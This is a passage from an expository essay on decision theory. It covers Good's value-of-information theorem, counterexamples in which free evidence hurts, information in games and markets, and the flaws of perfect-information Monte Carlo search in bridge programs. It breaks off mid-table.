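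Janina Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, was the first to publish the result, in a 1931 article titled "Why do we prefer probabilities relative to many data?". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence*, presents her as a neglected forerunner of Good. According to Pettigrew, she proved the more general result that one free observation is at least as good as another if it reveals everything the other does and more. He also credits her with the definition that all the later work is based on, in which an observation's value is the payoff of the act it leads one to choose.

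Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and in 1967 Good gave the short proof that philosophers usually cite. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations if a probability is already correct for the evidence at hand. Savage thought the result almost obvious because "the person is free to ignore the observation", as Wheeler quotes him in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*.

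Savage's remark is true only of someone who, after seeing the information, would still be willing to do what she thought best before seeing it. The most serious counterexamples involve people who would no longer be willing to do so.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof has four premises:

- Looking changes neither the state nor the payoffs of the acts.
- Looking costs nothing, and neither does working out what the result means.
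- The decision-maker will update her probabilities correctly, and the findings sort the states into separate cells. This means that each finding is true in exactly those states in which she would make it.
- She chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, both now and later.

A clue that is sometimes wrong can satisfy the third premise if the description of the state includes the clue's result. When the clue points to West, the statement "the clue pointed to West" is true whoever has the queen.

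The theorem's proof is valid, so a case where one of its premises is false cannot refute it. Such a case may still show that the advice to accept free information is wrong, if a reasonable person could be right to turn down accurate information even when it is free.

### Looking that changes something or costs something

Skyrms illustrates the first premise with a film by the comedians Abbott and Costello. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. When Abbott later asks whether it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Striking the match no longer gives them a flame, so the best act is no longer available and step 4 of the proof fails. This doesn't count against the advice, because a test that uses up the match is not free. The same premise also fails when other people know what someone has learned and react to it.

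Ordinary costs are easy to account for. Pettigrew subtracts the cost of an observation from its benefit, state by state if necessary, and compares the result with the value of whatever else the person could do with her time.

The cost of thinking is harder to include. Wheeler quotes Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. If the prize for naming the digit is $10, a guess is worth $1 on average, so computing the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. But expected-utility theory assumes that people already know every logical consequence of what they know, including the digit, so it assigns no value to computing it. Savage suspected that adding the cost of thinking to the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Good's own statement of the result applies only when the cost of collecting and using the evidence is negligible, so it gives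 no guidance on whether a long calculation is worthwhile.

Skyrms points out another limit. If there is always one more free fact to collect and the choice can always wait, a person who always collects the next fact before choosing will never choose. The theorem does not support this policy, because it compares choosing now with looking and then choosing.

### Findings that overlap

In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask about it, he answers "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre, so his answer is always true. You can then accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, you expect to lose 1/3 by accepting, so you decline. If you ask and only rule out the colour he doesn't name, you give teal a probability of 1/2 whichever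 answer you hear. The gamble then seems to be worth 1/2, so you always accept it and lose 1/3 on average.

If you know how he chooses his answers, you can avoid this mistake by updating on the fact that he gave the answer. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so you decline after hearing it and accept only after "rose or teal". Asking is then worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Card players do the same when they ask how likely West was to play a particular card with each possible hand. This example therefore shows only that a person who updates badly may do better not to ask. Skyrms gives more extreme cases, such as a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

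Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is harder to dismiss. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. You can judge the hand's position to within one. If it points to 53, your evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. If it points to 52, your evidence is that it points to 51, 52 or 53.

You can bet that the hand is at an odd position or that it is at an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, you expect to lose 10 cents on either bet, so you take neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. You can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even, so the bet on even seems to have a 2/3 chance of winning and an expected profit of about 7 cents. You buy it and lose 60 cents, because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, because the positions on either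 side of an odd number are even, and vice versa. You know beforehand that looking would lead you to make a losing bet, so you should not look.

Correcting this mistake as you did with the handkerchief would require knowing exactly what your evidence is. You have the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53, so if you knew that this was your evidence, you could work out the exact position. It is implausible that a blurred glance could tell you that much, so Ahmed and Salow conclude that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Views that allow this are forms of *evidence externalism*. Step 3 of the proof fails here because your new probabilities reflect only what the evidence rules out, not the chance of getting that evidence in each state.

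Some philosophers object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that advice which depends on it is not a platitude. Another objection is that people cannot act on evidence if they do not know what it is. Ahmed and Salow reply with the ancient story of Chrysippus' dog, which finds no scent of its quarry on two of three paths and so runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has one.

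The third objection is that a glance should make you most confident in the middle position. If you gave the true position a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, you would buy the winning bet and looking would help. Ahmed and Salow grant this, but show that with suitable prices for the bets, looking still hurts whenever each neighbour gets more than 1/4. Such probabilities would be reasonable for someone who is right about the position one time in three and never wrong by more than one place.

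Even then, looking is bad only for some decisions. Pettigrew considers a clock with 12 positions and a choice between betting on positions 1 to 6 and betting on 7 to 12. After looking, you always choose the winning bet, since at least two of the three positions you can't rule out are in the correct half. Looking also makes your beliefs about the time more accurate on average, by a common measure of accuracy, even though it would make you choose the losing side of a bet on odd or even.

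Miriam Schoenfield proved that, on average, the best policy is to update on the fact that you received your evidence. For someone who does so, the theorem holds for every kind of observation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could follow this policy with the clock. Pettigrew thinks that such cases can arise and that you should update on what you see. He concludes that you shouldn't look if you are about to bet on odd or even. If he is right, the clock is a counterexample to the advice, because looking is free, the evidence is true and you respond to it as you should, but you still lose.

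Findings can overlap without doing harm. John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that looking is safe in every decision if the findings are always true, learning something always includes learning that you have learned it, and, whenever two findings are compatible, one implies the other. Suppose West always shows a telltale sign when holding the queen, and declarer would notice the sign but conclude nothing from its absence. Declarer then misses a useful inference when East has the queen, but loses nothing by watching.

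### Evidence that makes nothing certain

The original theorem applies when people learn something for certain. But a glimpse of a card in poor light might only raise declarer's probability that it was the queen from 0.5 to 0.7. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Under this rule, declarer changes the probability that the card was the queen to 0.7, but doesn't change the probabilities of everything else given that it was, or wasn't, the queen. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information never has a negative value for people who follow this rule.

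Skyrms sketches the argument, treating each probability a person might end up with as a possible finding. Suppose declarer gives West a 0.6 chance of having the queen and expects a glimpse to change this to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances. Without the glimpse, declarer plays West for the queen and succeeds 60% of the time. With it, declarer plays West for the queen if the probability rises to 0.8 and East if it falls to 0.4, and succeeds (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 70% of the time.

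This requires declarer to trust the new probabilities in advance. West must have the queen in 80% of the deals where declarer ends up giving that a probability of 0.8. Skyrms shows that a condition of this kind is enough for the theorem, however the change in belief comes about. His example of someone who doesn't meet it is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but still expects them to be as dangerous as ever. Ulysses is right to have himself tied to the mast, but this doesn't show that free information can hurt, because he doesn't regard the song as information.

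Pettigrew reports that in 2021 Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the necessary and sufficient condition for looking first to be at least as good as not looking in every decision. On the supposition that your later self will expect a quantity to be at least some threshold, you must now expect that too, and this must hold for all quantities and thresholds. For example, on the supposition that your later self will expect at least 5 mm of rain next May, you must now expect at least 5 mm. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence*, also from 2021, extended the theorem to evidence that comes as likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

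### People who do not maximise expected payoff

Savage's *sure-thing principle* gives another route to the theorem. If you would prefer one option to another whether you learned that something was true or false, you should prefer it before you find out which. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew the Republicans would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. The principle also applies to the decision to look. Whatever you find, you will think your new choice at least as good as your old one, so you should prefer to look.

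Many people's preferences violate the principle. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, you have one of 100 lottery tickets. Option A pays £1 million on every ticket. Option B pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on the other ten. Allais thought most people would choose A. A second pair of options is the same except that tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing, and here he thought most people would choose B. If you have both preferences and learned that your ticket was not among the first 89, the two choices would become identical. In at least one of them, you would then be willing to take the option you now reject, so you would rather not find out.

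Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* theory allows such preferences. It values a gamble by starting with the worst payoff and adding each increase to the next better payoff, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that better payoff. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye works through an example in which the function squares the chance, so 1/2 counts as 1/4.

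| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) | Value now | Value after learning that it is not state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Gamble 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

The agent now prefers gamble 1. She can find out for free whether the state is state 3. If it is, both gambles pay nothing. If it isn't, she will switch to gamble 2. Looking therefore amounts to choosing gamble 2, which she now values half as much as gamble 1, so she refuses to look. Her preference changes because ruling out state 3 does not raise all the weights in the same proportion. It quadruples the weights on all the gains but less than doubles the weight on losing 1. Someone who maximised expected payoff would prefer gamble 2 both before and after ruling out state 3, so looking would not harm her.

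Ahmed and Salow compare this with taxation. A government that cares only about total national income cannot do worse by giving each of the country's states the tax system that suits it best. But if it also dislikes inequality, it can do worse, because those tax systems may widen the gap between the states. Similarly, a risk-averse agent who picks the best act for each finding may end up with payoffs that vary too much for her liking.

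Critics say that these preferences are irrational, since anyone who has them will pay to avoid free information. Ahmed and Salow list several replies, including that nobody actually charges people to keep information from them. Buchak's own reply is that learning is risky, because a true finding can move someone's beliefs further from the truth, and a cautious person may reasonably give this risk extra weight. The classical theory has odd consequences too. If the diminishing utility of money makes someone turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 however wealthy she is, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. If Buchak's agents are rational, they are a counterexample to the advice to always take free information, but philosophers still disagree about whether they are rational.

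The disagreement does not affect a declarer who only wants to make the contract. With just two payoffs, 1 and 0, the risk-weighted value depends only on the chance of success and rises with it, so free information can't hurt.

People who have no exact probabilities can also prefer not to look. Wheeler gives the example of someone who puts the chance that Germany will win the next World Cup anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. She is about to toss a fair coin. She can pay €0.50, or take a bet that wins €1 if "heads" and "Germany wins" are both true or both false, and otherwise loses €1. Her chance of winning the bet is 1/2 whatever Germany's chances are, so the bet is worth €0 and she takes it. If she sees the coin first, the bet depends only on Germany, and her chance of winning could be as low as 0.1. If she chooses by the worst case, she now values the bet at −€0.80 and pays the €0.50 instead. This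 happens whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she would rather not see it.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, conclude that Good's theorem does not hold under the plausible decision rules for imprecise probabilities. They find it puzzling that a rational person might pay to avoid free evidence, and they favour rules that permit her to avoid it over rules that require her to. The worst-case rule requires avoiding the evidence in Wheeler's example.

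Skyrms describes a failure that comes from a different way of calculating expected payoffs. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it. Suppose a closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An open box contains $1,000, and you may take both. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, an evidential theorist takes only the closed box, which she values at $600,000, against $401,000 for both. Now suppose she may look inside the closed box before choosing. She knows that after looking she would take both boxes, whatever she saw. If people who look are just as predictable, looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so she refuses to look.

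A *causal* decision theorist counts only what an act would bring about, so she takes both boxes whether or not she looks, and loses nothing by looking. This case refutes the advice only for people who accept evidential decision theory. Pettigrew reports a proof by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad family of theories, the value of information theorem holds only for causal theories of one kind.

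### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow instead advise making your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. They call this *Conditionality*. Suppose you can bet on heads or tails, and the question is whether it will rain tomorrow. You now have four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. The best of the four is at least as good as the better of the original two, because the four include those two. This argument doesn't use expected payoffs. It assumes only that you can rank your options consistently, which Buchak's agents can do.

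You can use the answer without learning it. If a computer can detect what the coin is made of and place your bet, you can program it to bet one way for one metal and the other way for another.

Good's advice follows from Conditionality if two further claims are true. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question, which is false in the clock example. The second is that choosing after you learn the answer has the same result as deciding now how your act will depend on it. This is false for Buchak's agent, who would decide now to take gamble 1 whatever the answer, but would choose gamble 2 after learning that the state is not state 3.

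Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak to replace Good's theorem. A person who chooses immediately also makes her act depend on the answer to a question, if we count questions whose answers she already knows. Conditionality therefore does not require even an ordinary maximiser of expected payoff to wait for free evidence. It also implies nothing about observations like the glance at the clock. Ye proposes instead that a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense, is always at least as good for someone who is certain to follow the plan that looked best before she observed anything, because more information gives her more plans to choose from.

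Ye applies this to a clock with four positions and the same two bets. Suppose you are 80% reliable at recognising what your evidence is. If you look and then act on your new beliefs, you lose 40 cents on average. If you decide beforehand to buy the opposite bet each time, you gain 20 cents on average. But to carry out this plan, you have to pay 60 cents for a bet that you then think has only a 1/3 chance of winning $1.

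Some philosophers think a rational person should be *resolute* and keep to her plan. Others think she should be *sophisticated*, which means predicting what she will want to do later and allowing for it now. A sophisticated person expects to buy the losing bet if she looks at the clock, so she doesn't look.

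## When other people react to what you know

Good's theorem does not cover cases where other people react to what someone has learned. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the single-person theory to competitive situations, where gathering information about nature can change what competitors do.

The usual way to predict behaviour in such cases is to look for an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only their own.

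### A guess that gives the card away

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a guessing game that it credits to *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. The players' combined payoff is therefore $2 higher when their guesses differ.

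Suppose neither player has seen the card. Player 2 gets $2 by copying player 1's guess, or a 50% chance of $6 by contradicting it. Contradicting is worth $3 on average, so player 2 contradicts, and each player expects $3.

Now suppose player 1 sees the card first, and player 2 knows this. If player 1 names the true colour, contradicting her would earn player 2 nothing, so player 2 copies and each gets $2. Lying does not help player 1. If player 2 ever contradicted her, she would do strictly better by always telling the truth, because a contradicted guess earns her $6 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while a copied guess earns $2 either way. But player 2 would never contradict someone who always tells the truth. In equilibrium, player 2 always copies, and player 1 gets a dollar less than she would without seeing the card.

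If player 2 had kept contradicting her, player 1 would have earned $6. The information itself was worth $3 to her, and player 2's reaction cost her $4.

Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation does not help player 1. She could promise to guess at random, but if player 2 believed her, she could earn $6 by breaking the promise. A machine that made her guesses for her would solve the problem. If its guesses were right slightly less than two thirds of the time, player 2 would still do better to guess the opposite, and player 1 would average almost $4, more than she expected before she saw the card. Seeing the card leaves her worse off only because she cannot commit herself to using the information sparingly.

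These are the average payoffs in dollars for each arrangement:

| Who sees the card | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1, and player 2 knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, and player 2 doesn't suspect it | 6 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 1 | 4 |
| Both, openly | 2 | 2 |

Player 2 gains from seeing the card even if player 1 knows that player 2 has seen it. Player 1 still has to guess without seeing it. Player 2 makes the same guess if she is right, and they get $2 each, or contradicts her if she is wrong and gets $6. Since player 2 guesses last, nobody can react to what that guess reveals about the card.

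In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game and can influence the players by choosing what to tell them. A maven who had seen the card could sell that information to player 2 for up to $1, or charge player 1 up to $2 for not selling it.

A sale can also fail because the buyer knows the seller is better informed. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100 to its owner, and is always worth 20% more to a buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at $55, and each gains $5 on average. If the owner has had it appraised and the buyer knows this, they cannot agree on a price. Below $100, the owner would sell only if the painting were worthless. At $100 or more, she would sell either way, but the painting would be worth only $60 to the buyer on average. *Chapter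 2 Information Slides* (2014), from a course in game theory, lists this among the advantages of poor information, because others will trade with someone whose superior knowledge they do not have to fear.

### Looking in secret

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to how such examples compare payoffs. The $3 and the $2 come from equilibria of two different games, one in which player 2 knows that player 1 is uninformed and another in which player 2 knows that player 1 is informed. Neyman argued that both situations belong in one larger game, and proved that if only one player's information improves in that game, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

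Suppose player 1 sees the card with probability *k* and otherwise tosses a coin for her guess. Player 2 knows *k* but not whether player 1 has seen the card. If player 1 tells the truth when she has seen it, her guess is right with probability (1 + *k*)/2, so contradicting it earns player 2 an average of 3 − 3*k* dollars, while copying it earns $2.

If *k* is below 1/3, player 2 contradicts. Player 1 then earns $6 when she has seen the card and $3 on average when she hasn't. If *k* is above 1/3, player 2 copies, and player 1 earns $2 either way. In both cases, she does at least as well with the information as without it. Player 2's suspicion that she has seen the card hurts her, even when she hasn't seen it.

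The reason is that the other players do the same thing whether or not she has looked. She can therefore treat their behaviour as part of the state, which makes her choice a single-person problem, so Good's theorem applies.

Neyman's result does not help someone who must decide in full view whether to look, because she is choosing between two different games. Looking in secret is not enough either, because if player 1 can do so for free, player 2 should expect her to look and will copy her guess. Player 1 would then do better if she could prove that she had no chance to look.

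### News that destroys insurance

The loss in the card game occurred because one player's guess revealed her information. Information can also do harm when everyone receives it at the same time and no one outwits anyone else.

The course slides give an example with two workers, Smith and Jones. At the end of the year, their employer will fire one of them at random and promote the other. The fired worker will end up with 0 and the promoted one with 100. Both are risk-averse, so they agree that the promoted worker will pay the fired one 50, which guarantees each of them 50.

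Suppose each worker's utility is the square root of the amount they receive. Without the agreement, each worker faces an even chance of 0 or 100, which has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25. The agreement gives each a sure 50, so it is worth 25 to each worker.

Now suppose that, before they sign, an outsider offers to tell them both who will lose his job. Once they know, the one who is safe has no reason to promise the other 50, so there is no agreement. Before hearing the news, each therefore faces an even chance of 0 or 100 again, and would pay up to 25 to keep the outsider quiet. Smith can't protect himself by refusing to listen, because Jones, if he listens, will sign only if he hears that he will be fired.

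Hirshleifer (1971) made the general argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, and economists call the loss the *Hirshleifer effect*. If people learn the true state before they have traded, each of them risks finding that their own possessions are worth less. Risk-averse people would pay an outsider not to announce it. The same news does no harm after Smith and Jones have signed. Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when public news arrives. They then have no reason to pay to get or prevent news that cannot improve production.

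In his main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year in a good state, with probability 0.6, or 80 in a bad state. They can trade claims to next year's corn that deliver in only one of the states. Because they are all alike, they have nothing to insure against each other. Public news about the state changes the prices of the claims but not what anyone eats, so expected utility is 9.54 with or without it. But someone who privately learns which state will occur can sell uninformed people claims on the other state. This raises her expected utility to 10.21, and her gain comes entirely from the others' losses. People may therefore spend resources to acquire information that is useless to them as a group.

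Production changes this. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose the state in which it will grow. Before any news, a claim to one unit of corn costs 0.3 if it pays in the good state and 0.5 if it pays in the bad state, so everyone plants for the bad state. If everyone learns that the good state is coming, they plant for that instead, and each has 202.5 units next year rather than 200. A person who learns it privately still plants for the bad state. She knows that crop won't grow, but she can sell the claims to it for 1.25 and buy more than four units of good-state corn.

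Public news can therefore have a benefit that may outweigh the lost insurance. Suppose early warning lets the fired worker find another job and end up with *x* instead of 0. The news then makes Smith and Jones better off on average if *x* is more than about 17, even if it arrives before they can sign. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects in a whole economy, where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but limits their ability to share risks through trade. When sharing risks works better than self-protection, the information is undesirable even if it is free and accurate.

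### Why pure opponents cannot punish knowledge

A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, give an example in which chance picks game A or game B with equal probability. Player 1 then chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and the entry in that row and column is the amount player 2 pays player 1.

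| | Game A, column 1 | Game A, column 2 | Game B, column 1 | Game B, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If neither player knows which game they are playing, they play the average of the two. Row 1 yields 3.5 or 2.5 and row 2 yields 2 or 1, so player 1 chooses row 1, player 2 chooses column 2, and player 1's expected payoff is 2.5. The next table gives player 1's equilibrium payoff in each case, assuming both players know who is informed.

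| | Player 2 does not know the game | Player 2 knows the game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not know the game | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| Player 1 knows the game | 2.79 | 2.14 |

Player 1 gains by learning which game it is, whether or not player 2 knows, and the same is true for player 2. In any two-player zero-sum game, learning more never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a short proof. A player's equilibrium payoff is the highest average payoff she can guarantee whatever her opponent does. When she learns more, she keeps all her old strategies and gets some new ones, while her opponent's strategies stay the same, so the payoff she can guarantee cannot fall.

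An opponent in a zero-sum game is already trying to minimize your payoff, so hearing that you know more gives her no new way to hurt you. In the card game, player 1 can guarantee only $2, with or without seeing the card. The third dollar, which she lost, had depended on player 2 contradicting her out of self-interest.

If both players learn which game it is, however, player 1's payoff falls from 2.50 to 2.14. In a zero-sum game, news that reaches both players must hurt one of them if it changes the equilibrium payoff.

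Bridge is zero-sum between the two sides. Each side has two players who see different cards, but the argument about guarantees still applies to declarer. If declarer glimpses West's queen, this cannot lower the score declarer can guarantee, even if the defenders notice the glimpse. If the queen falls face up on the table, East sees it too, and the argument no longer applies.

### When more information is good for everyone

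In another version of the card game, each player gets $3 if both guess correctly and nothing otherwise. With no information, player 2 copies player 1 and each expects $1.50. If either of them openly sees the card, both can name the true colour and get $3 each, so neither has a reason to fear what the other knows.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, under one condition, better information gives players an equilibrium at least as good for each of them as any they had with less. The condition is that, with the better information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could achieve. Some equilibrium yields that combination, since nobody could gain by departing from it. With less information, the players have fewer strategies and can achieve nothing new, so no equilibrium can be better for any of them. Partners at bridge meet the condition if the opponents'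 play stays fixed, because they share a score. There may also be worse equilibria, and the theorem does not guarantee that players will avoid them.

The condition is also necessary in a sense. If the players' interests conflict over which achievable payoffs are best, there is a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The original card game has such a conflict because player 1's best result is $6 for herself and nothing for player 2.

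Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a small amount of extra information can have negative value in almost every game, unless one restricts which features of the game may change along with it. Their simplest example is the second mover in a game where moving first is an advantage. If a town has room for only one shop, a trader who sees that a rival has already opened has to stay out, and the rival can count on this.

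A player who earns less than a worse-informed rival is not necessarily harmed by the extra information. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes an investment game in which one player knows the state of the economy exactly and the other gets only a rough signal. In the state where cooperation matters most, the informed player invests without knowing whether the other will. The other player invests only after a good signal, and can then be sure that the informed player is investing too. If joint investment in that state earns each player 0.75 and investing alone loses 0.25, the informed player averages 0.25 there and the poorly informed one 0.375. Their payoffs are equal in the other states. This compares two players in one game, so it does not show that the informed player would gain by knowing less.

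### Ranking information across games

Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which one clue is better than another for every single-person decision. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel report a counterpart for two-player zero-sum games, proved by Pęski. In the simplest case, where the players' clues are independent given the state, a new pair of clues is better for a player than the old pair in every such game exactly when her old clue is a garbled copy of her new one and her opponent's new clue is a garbled copy of his old one. If both players' clues improve, she does better in some games and worse in others.

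Lehrer and Rosenberg studied how the value of information can change as the information in a zero-sum game gets finer. Suppose a declarer with no opponents to worry about already knows whether the layout is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Learning to tell 1 from 2 is worth the same to her whether or not she can also tell 3 from 4, because she plans for each pair separately. This also holds in a zero-sum game where both players always learn the same things, but it is the only restriction on the value of information there, so finer public news can help a player, then hurt her, then help her again, by any amounts.

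If only one player learns anything, even this regularity disappears, because her uninformed opponent must use the same strategy in all four layouts. More information still never lowers the informed player's payoff, but any pattern consistent with that rule occurs in some game.

Outside zero-sum games, Gossner (1997), in *Comparison of information structures*, calls one arrangement of information *richer* than another if it preserves every *correlated equilibrium* in every game. These are equilibria in which players may also coordinate through private signals. In the published version (2000), Gossner proves that one arrangement is richer than another exactly when all the players can use what they know to faithfully reproduce what they would have known under the other.

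A player cannot always undo the effect of information by ignoring it. In the card game, Player 1 can pretend not to have seen the card, but she still knows its colour and will be tempted to use it, so the players lose the equilibrium worth $3 each. If both players instead saw a coin toss unrelated to the card, each could safely ignore it as long as the other did.

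## What goes wrong when the best play is computed with all cards visible

A declarer wants the strategy with the highest hidden-state value, but computers find the best play much faster when every card is visible. In *perfect information Monte Carlo* (PIMC), a program therefore deals the unseen cards at random many times, solves each deal double dummy and averages the results. David Levy proposed this for bridge in 1989, and Ginsberg's GIB, introduced in 1998, was the first serious bridge program to use it. *MAPLE* (2026) still treats it as a standard search method for games with hidden information.

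### The procedure

To choose a card, the program takes four steps:

1. It deals the unseen cards at random many times and keeps the layouts that fit the bidding and the play so far.
2. For each card it could play now, and for each sampled layout, it works out the double-dummy result of playing that card. Both sides then play perfectly to the end, seeing everything.
3. It adds up each card's results over all the layouts.
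4. It plays the card with the highest total.

At its next turn, it starts again with new layouts.

GIB usually sampled 50 layouts, but it sampled 500 in a 1998 contest against leading human players. To make the layouts fit the bidding, it turned the auction into limits on each hand, dealt hands within those limits, and threw out any that it would have bid differently under its own rules. Checking every earlier card this way would have taken too long, so GIB estimated how likely each defender was to hold a key card, given the play, and weighted the layouts to match.

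These estimates could miss what an opponent's play reveals. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a contract for 12 tricks in which West wins the ace of diamonds and then leads a low club. One more trick would defeat the contract, so West would be unlikely to risk leading away from the queen of clubs. A good declarer infers that West does not have the queen, but the program GIB finesses for it anyway. Weighting the sampled deals better would fix this mistake, but the faults described below remain even if the sample matches the true probabilities exactly.

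### Why averaging looks right

*Game playing*, a set of lecture slides for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the intuition behind the method, which is that dealing the cards seems like one big roll of the dice at the start of the game. In backgammon, averaging over the dice is correct because players see each roll before they move and can choose the best reply to it. In bridge, the deal comes before the play, but no player sees all the cards. The method assumes that both sides can see everything once the cards are dealt, as another set of course notes, *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, points out.

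Here *m* is a card that declarer could play now, σ is a strategy for the rest of the play, and *u(m, σ, s)* is the payoff in layout *s*. We take the defenders' play as given for now.

**PIMC score of *m*** = sum over *s* of [ *p(s)* × max over σ of *u(m, σ, s)* ]

**Real value of *m*** = max over σ of [ sum over *s* of *p(s) u(m, σ, s)* ]

PIMC chooses the current card once for all the layouts, as declarer must, but it chooses every later play separately for each layout. It therefore scores the card by the value of the resulting position with all cards visible, while declarer needs the value of that position when the defenders' cards are hidden.

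### Four lines of play

Ginsberg's example is a bridge deal in which declarer can either guess which defender has the queen of spades or avoid the guess with a clever line of play. Declarer has four choices, and each defender is equally likely to have the queen.

| Line of play | Double-dummy result if West has the queen | Double-dummy result if East has the queen | PIMC score | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
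| A: play West for the queen | Makes | Fails | 50% | 50% |
| B: play East for the queen | Fails | Makes | 50% | 50% |
| C: put off the guess | Makes | Makes | 100% | 50% |
| D: the clever line | Makes | Makes | 100% | 100% |

Line C gets a perfect score because, wherever the queen is, some continuation makes the contract. The double-dummy solver finesses against West when West has the queen and against East when East has it. Declarer at the table must guess which way to finesse, with no more information than before, and is right half the time. PIMC gives C and D the same score, so it picks one at random and makes the contract 75% of the time.

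If line D works only 90% of the time, PIMC gives it 90% and still gives C 100%, so it chooses C. Declarer's real chance is then 50% instead of 90%. PIMC makes the same mistake whenever D's chance is above 50% and below 100%, and the loss is largest when D is nearly certain to work.

PIMC's score can also fall when declarer has learned nothing unfavorable. After line C, if declarer can put off the guess again, PIMC still puts the chance of success at 100%. When declarer has to choose a finesse and no later decisions remain, the score drops to the correct 50%. A sound estimate can't be certain to fall like this, because a probability held now should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

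### The size of the error

PIMC overestimates line C's chance by 1/2, which is exactly the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the guess still to come.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that, in general, PIMC's score for a card is its real value plus the EVPI of all the decisions the card leaves open. Lines A, B and D leave nothing to guess, so PIMC scores them correctly. If West has the queen with probability 0.7, line C's real value is 70%, because declarer can play West for the queen. PIMC adds the EVPI of 30 percentage points and again gets 100%. Choosing C over a 90% line then lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

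This also limits how much PIMC can lose by choosing the worse play. If PIMC prefers C to D, then C's real value plus its EVPI must be at least as high as D's real value plus its EVPI. The loss can therefore be no more than the amount by which C's EVPI exceeds D's. In the example with an even guess, the limit is 50 points and the actual loss is 40.

PIMC counts the EVPI as though declarer had already gained it, so a play scores no higher for revealing information. Ginsberg notes that PIMC never suggests a play in order to gather information.

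### Strategy fusion

PIMC's treatment of line C is an example of *strategy fusion*. In *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024) measure this fault by counting the information sets in which a way of playing calls for different moves at different positions. After line C, there is one such set, which contains the positions "queen with West" and "queen with East".

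In *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), Frank and Basin studied search methods for games with hidden cards, using bridge as their test case. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues credit them with identifying strategy fusion and a separate fault, non-locality, which arises because the right move at one point can depend on other branches of the game.

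*Game playing* has an example with only four cards in each hand. These suits fit its figures:

| Player | Cards |
|---|---|
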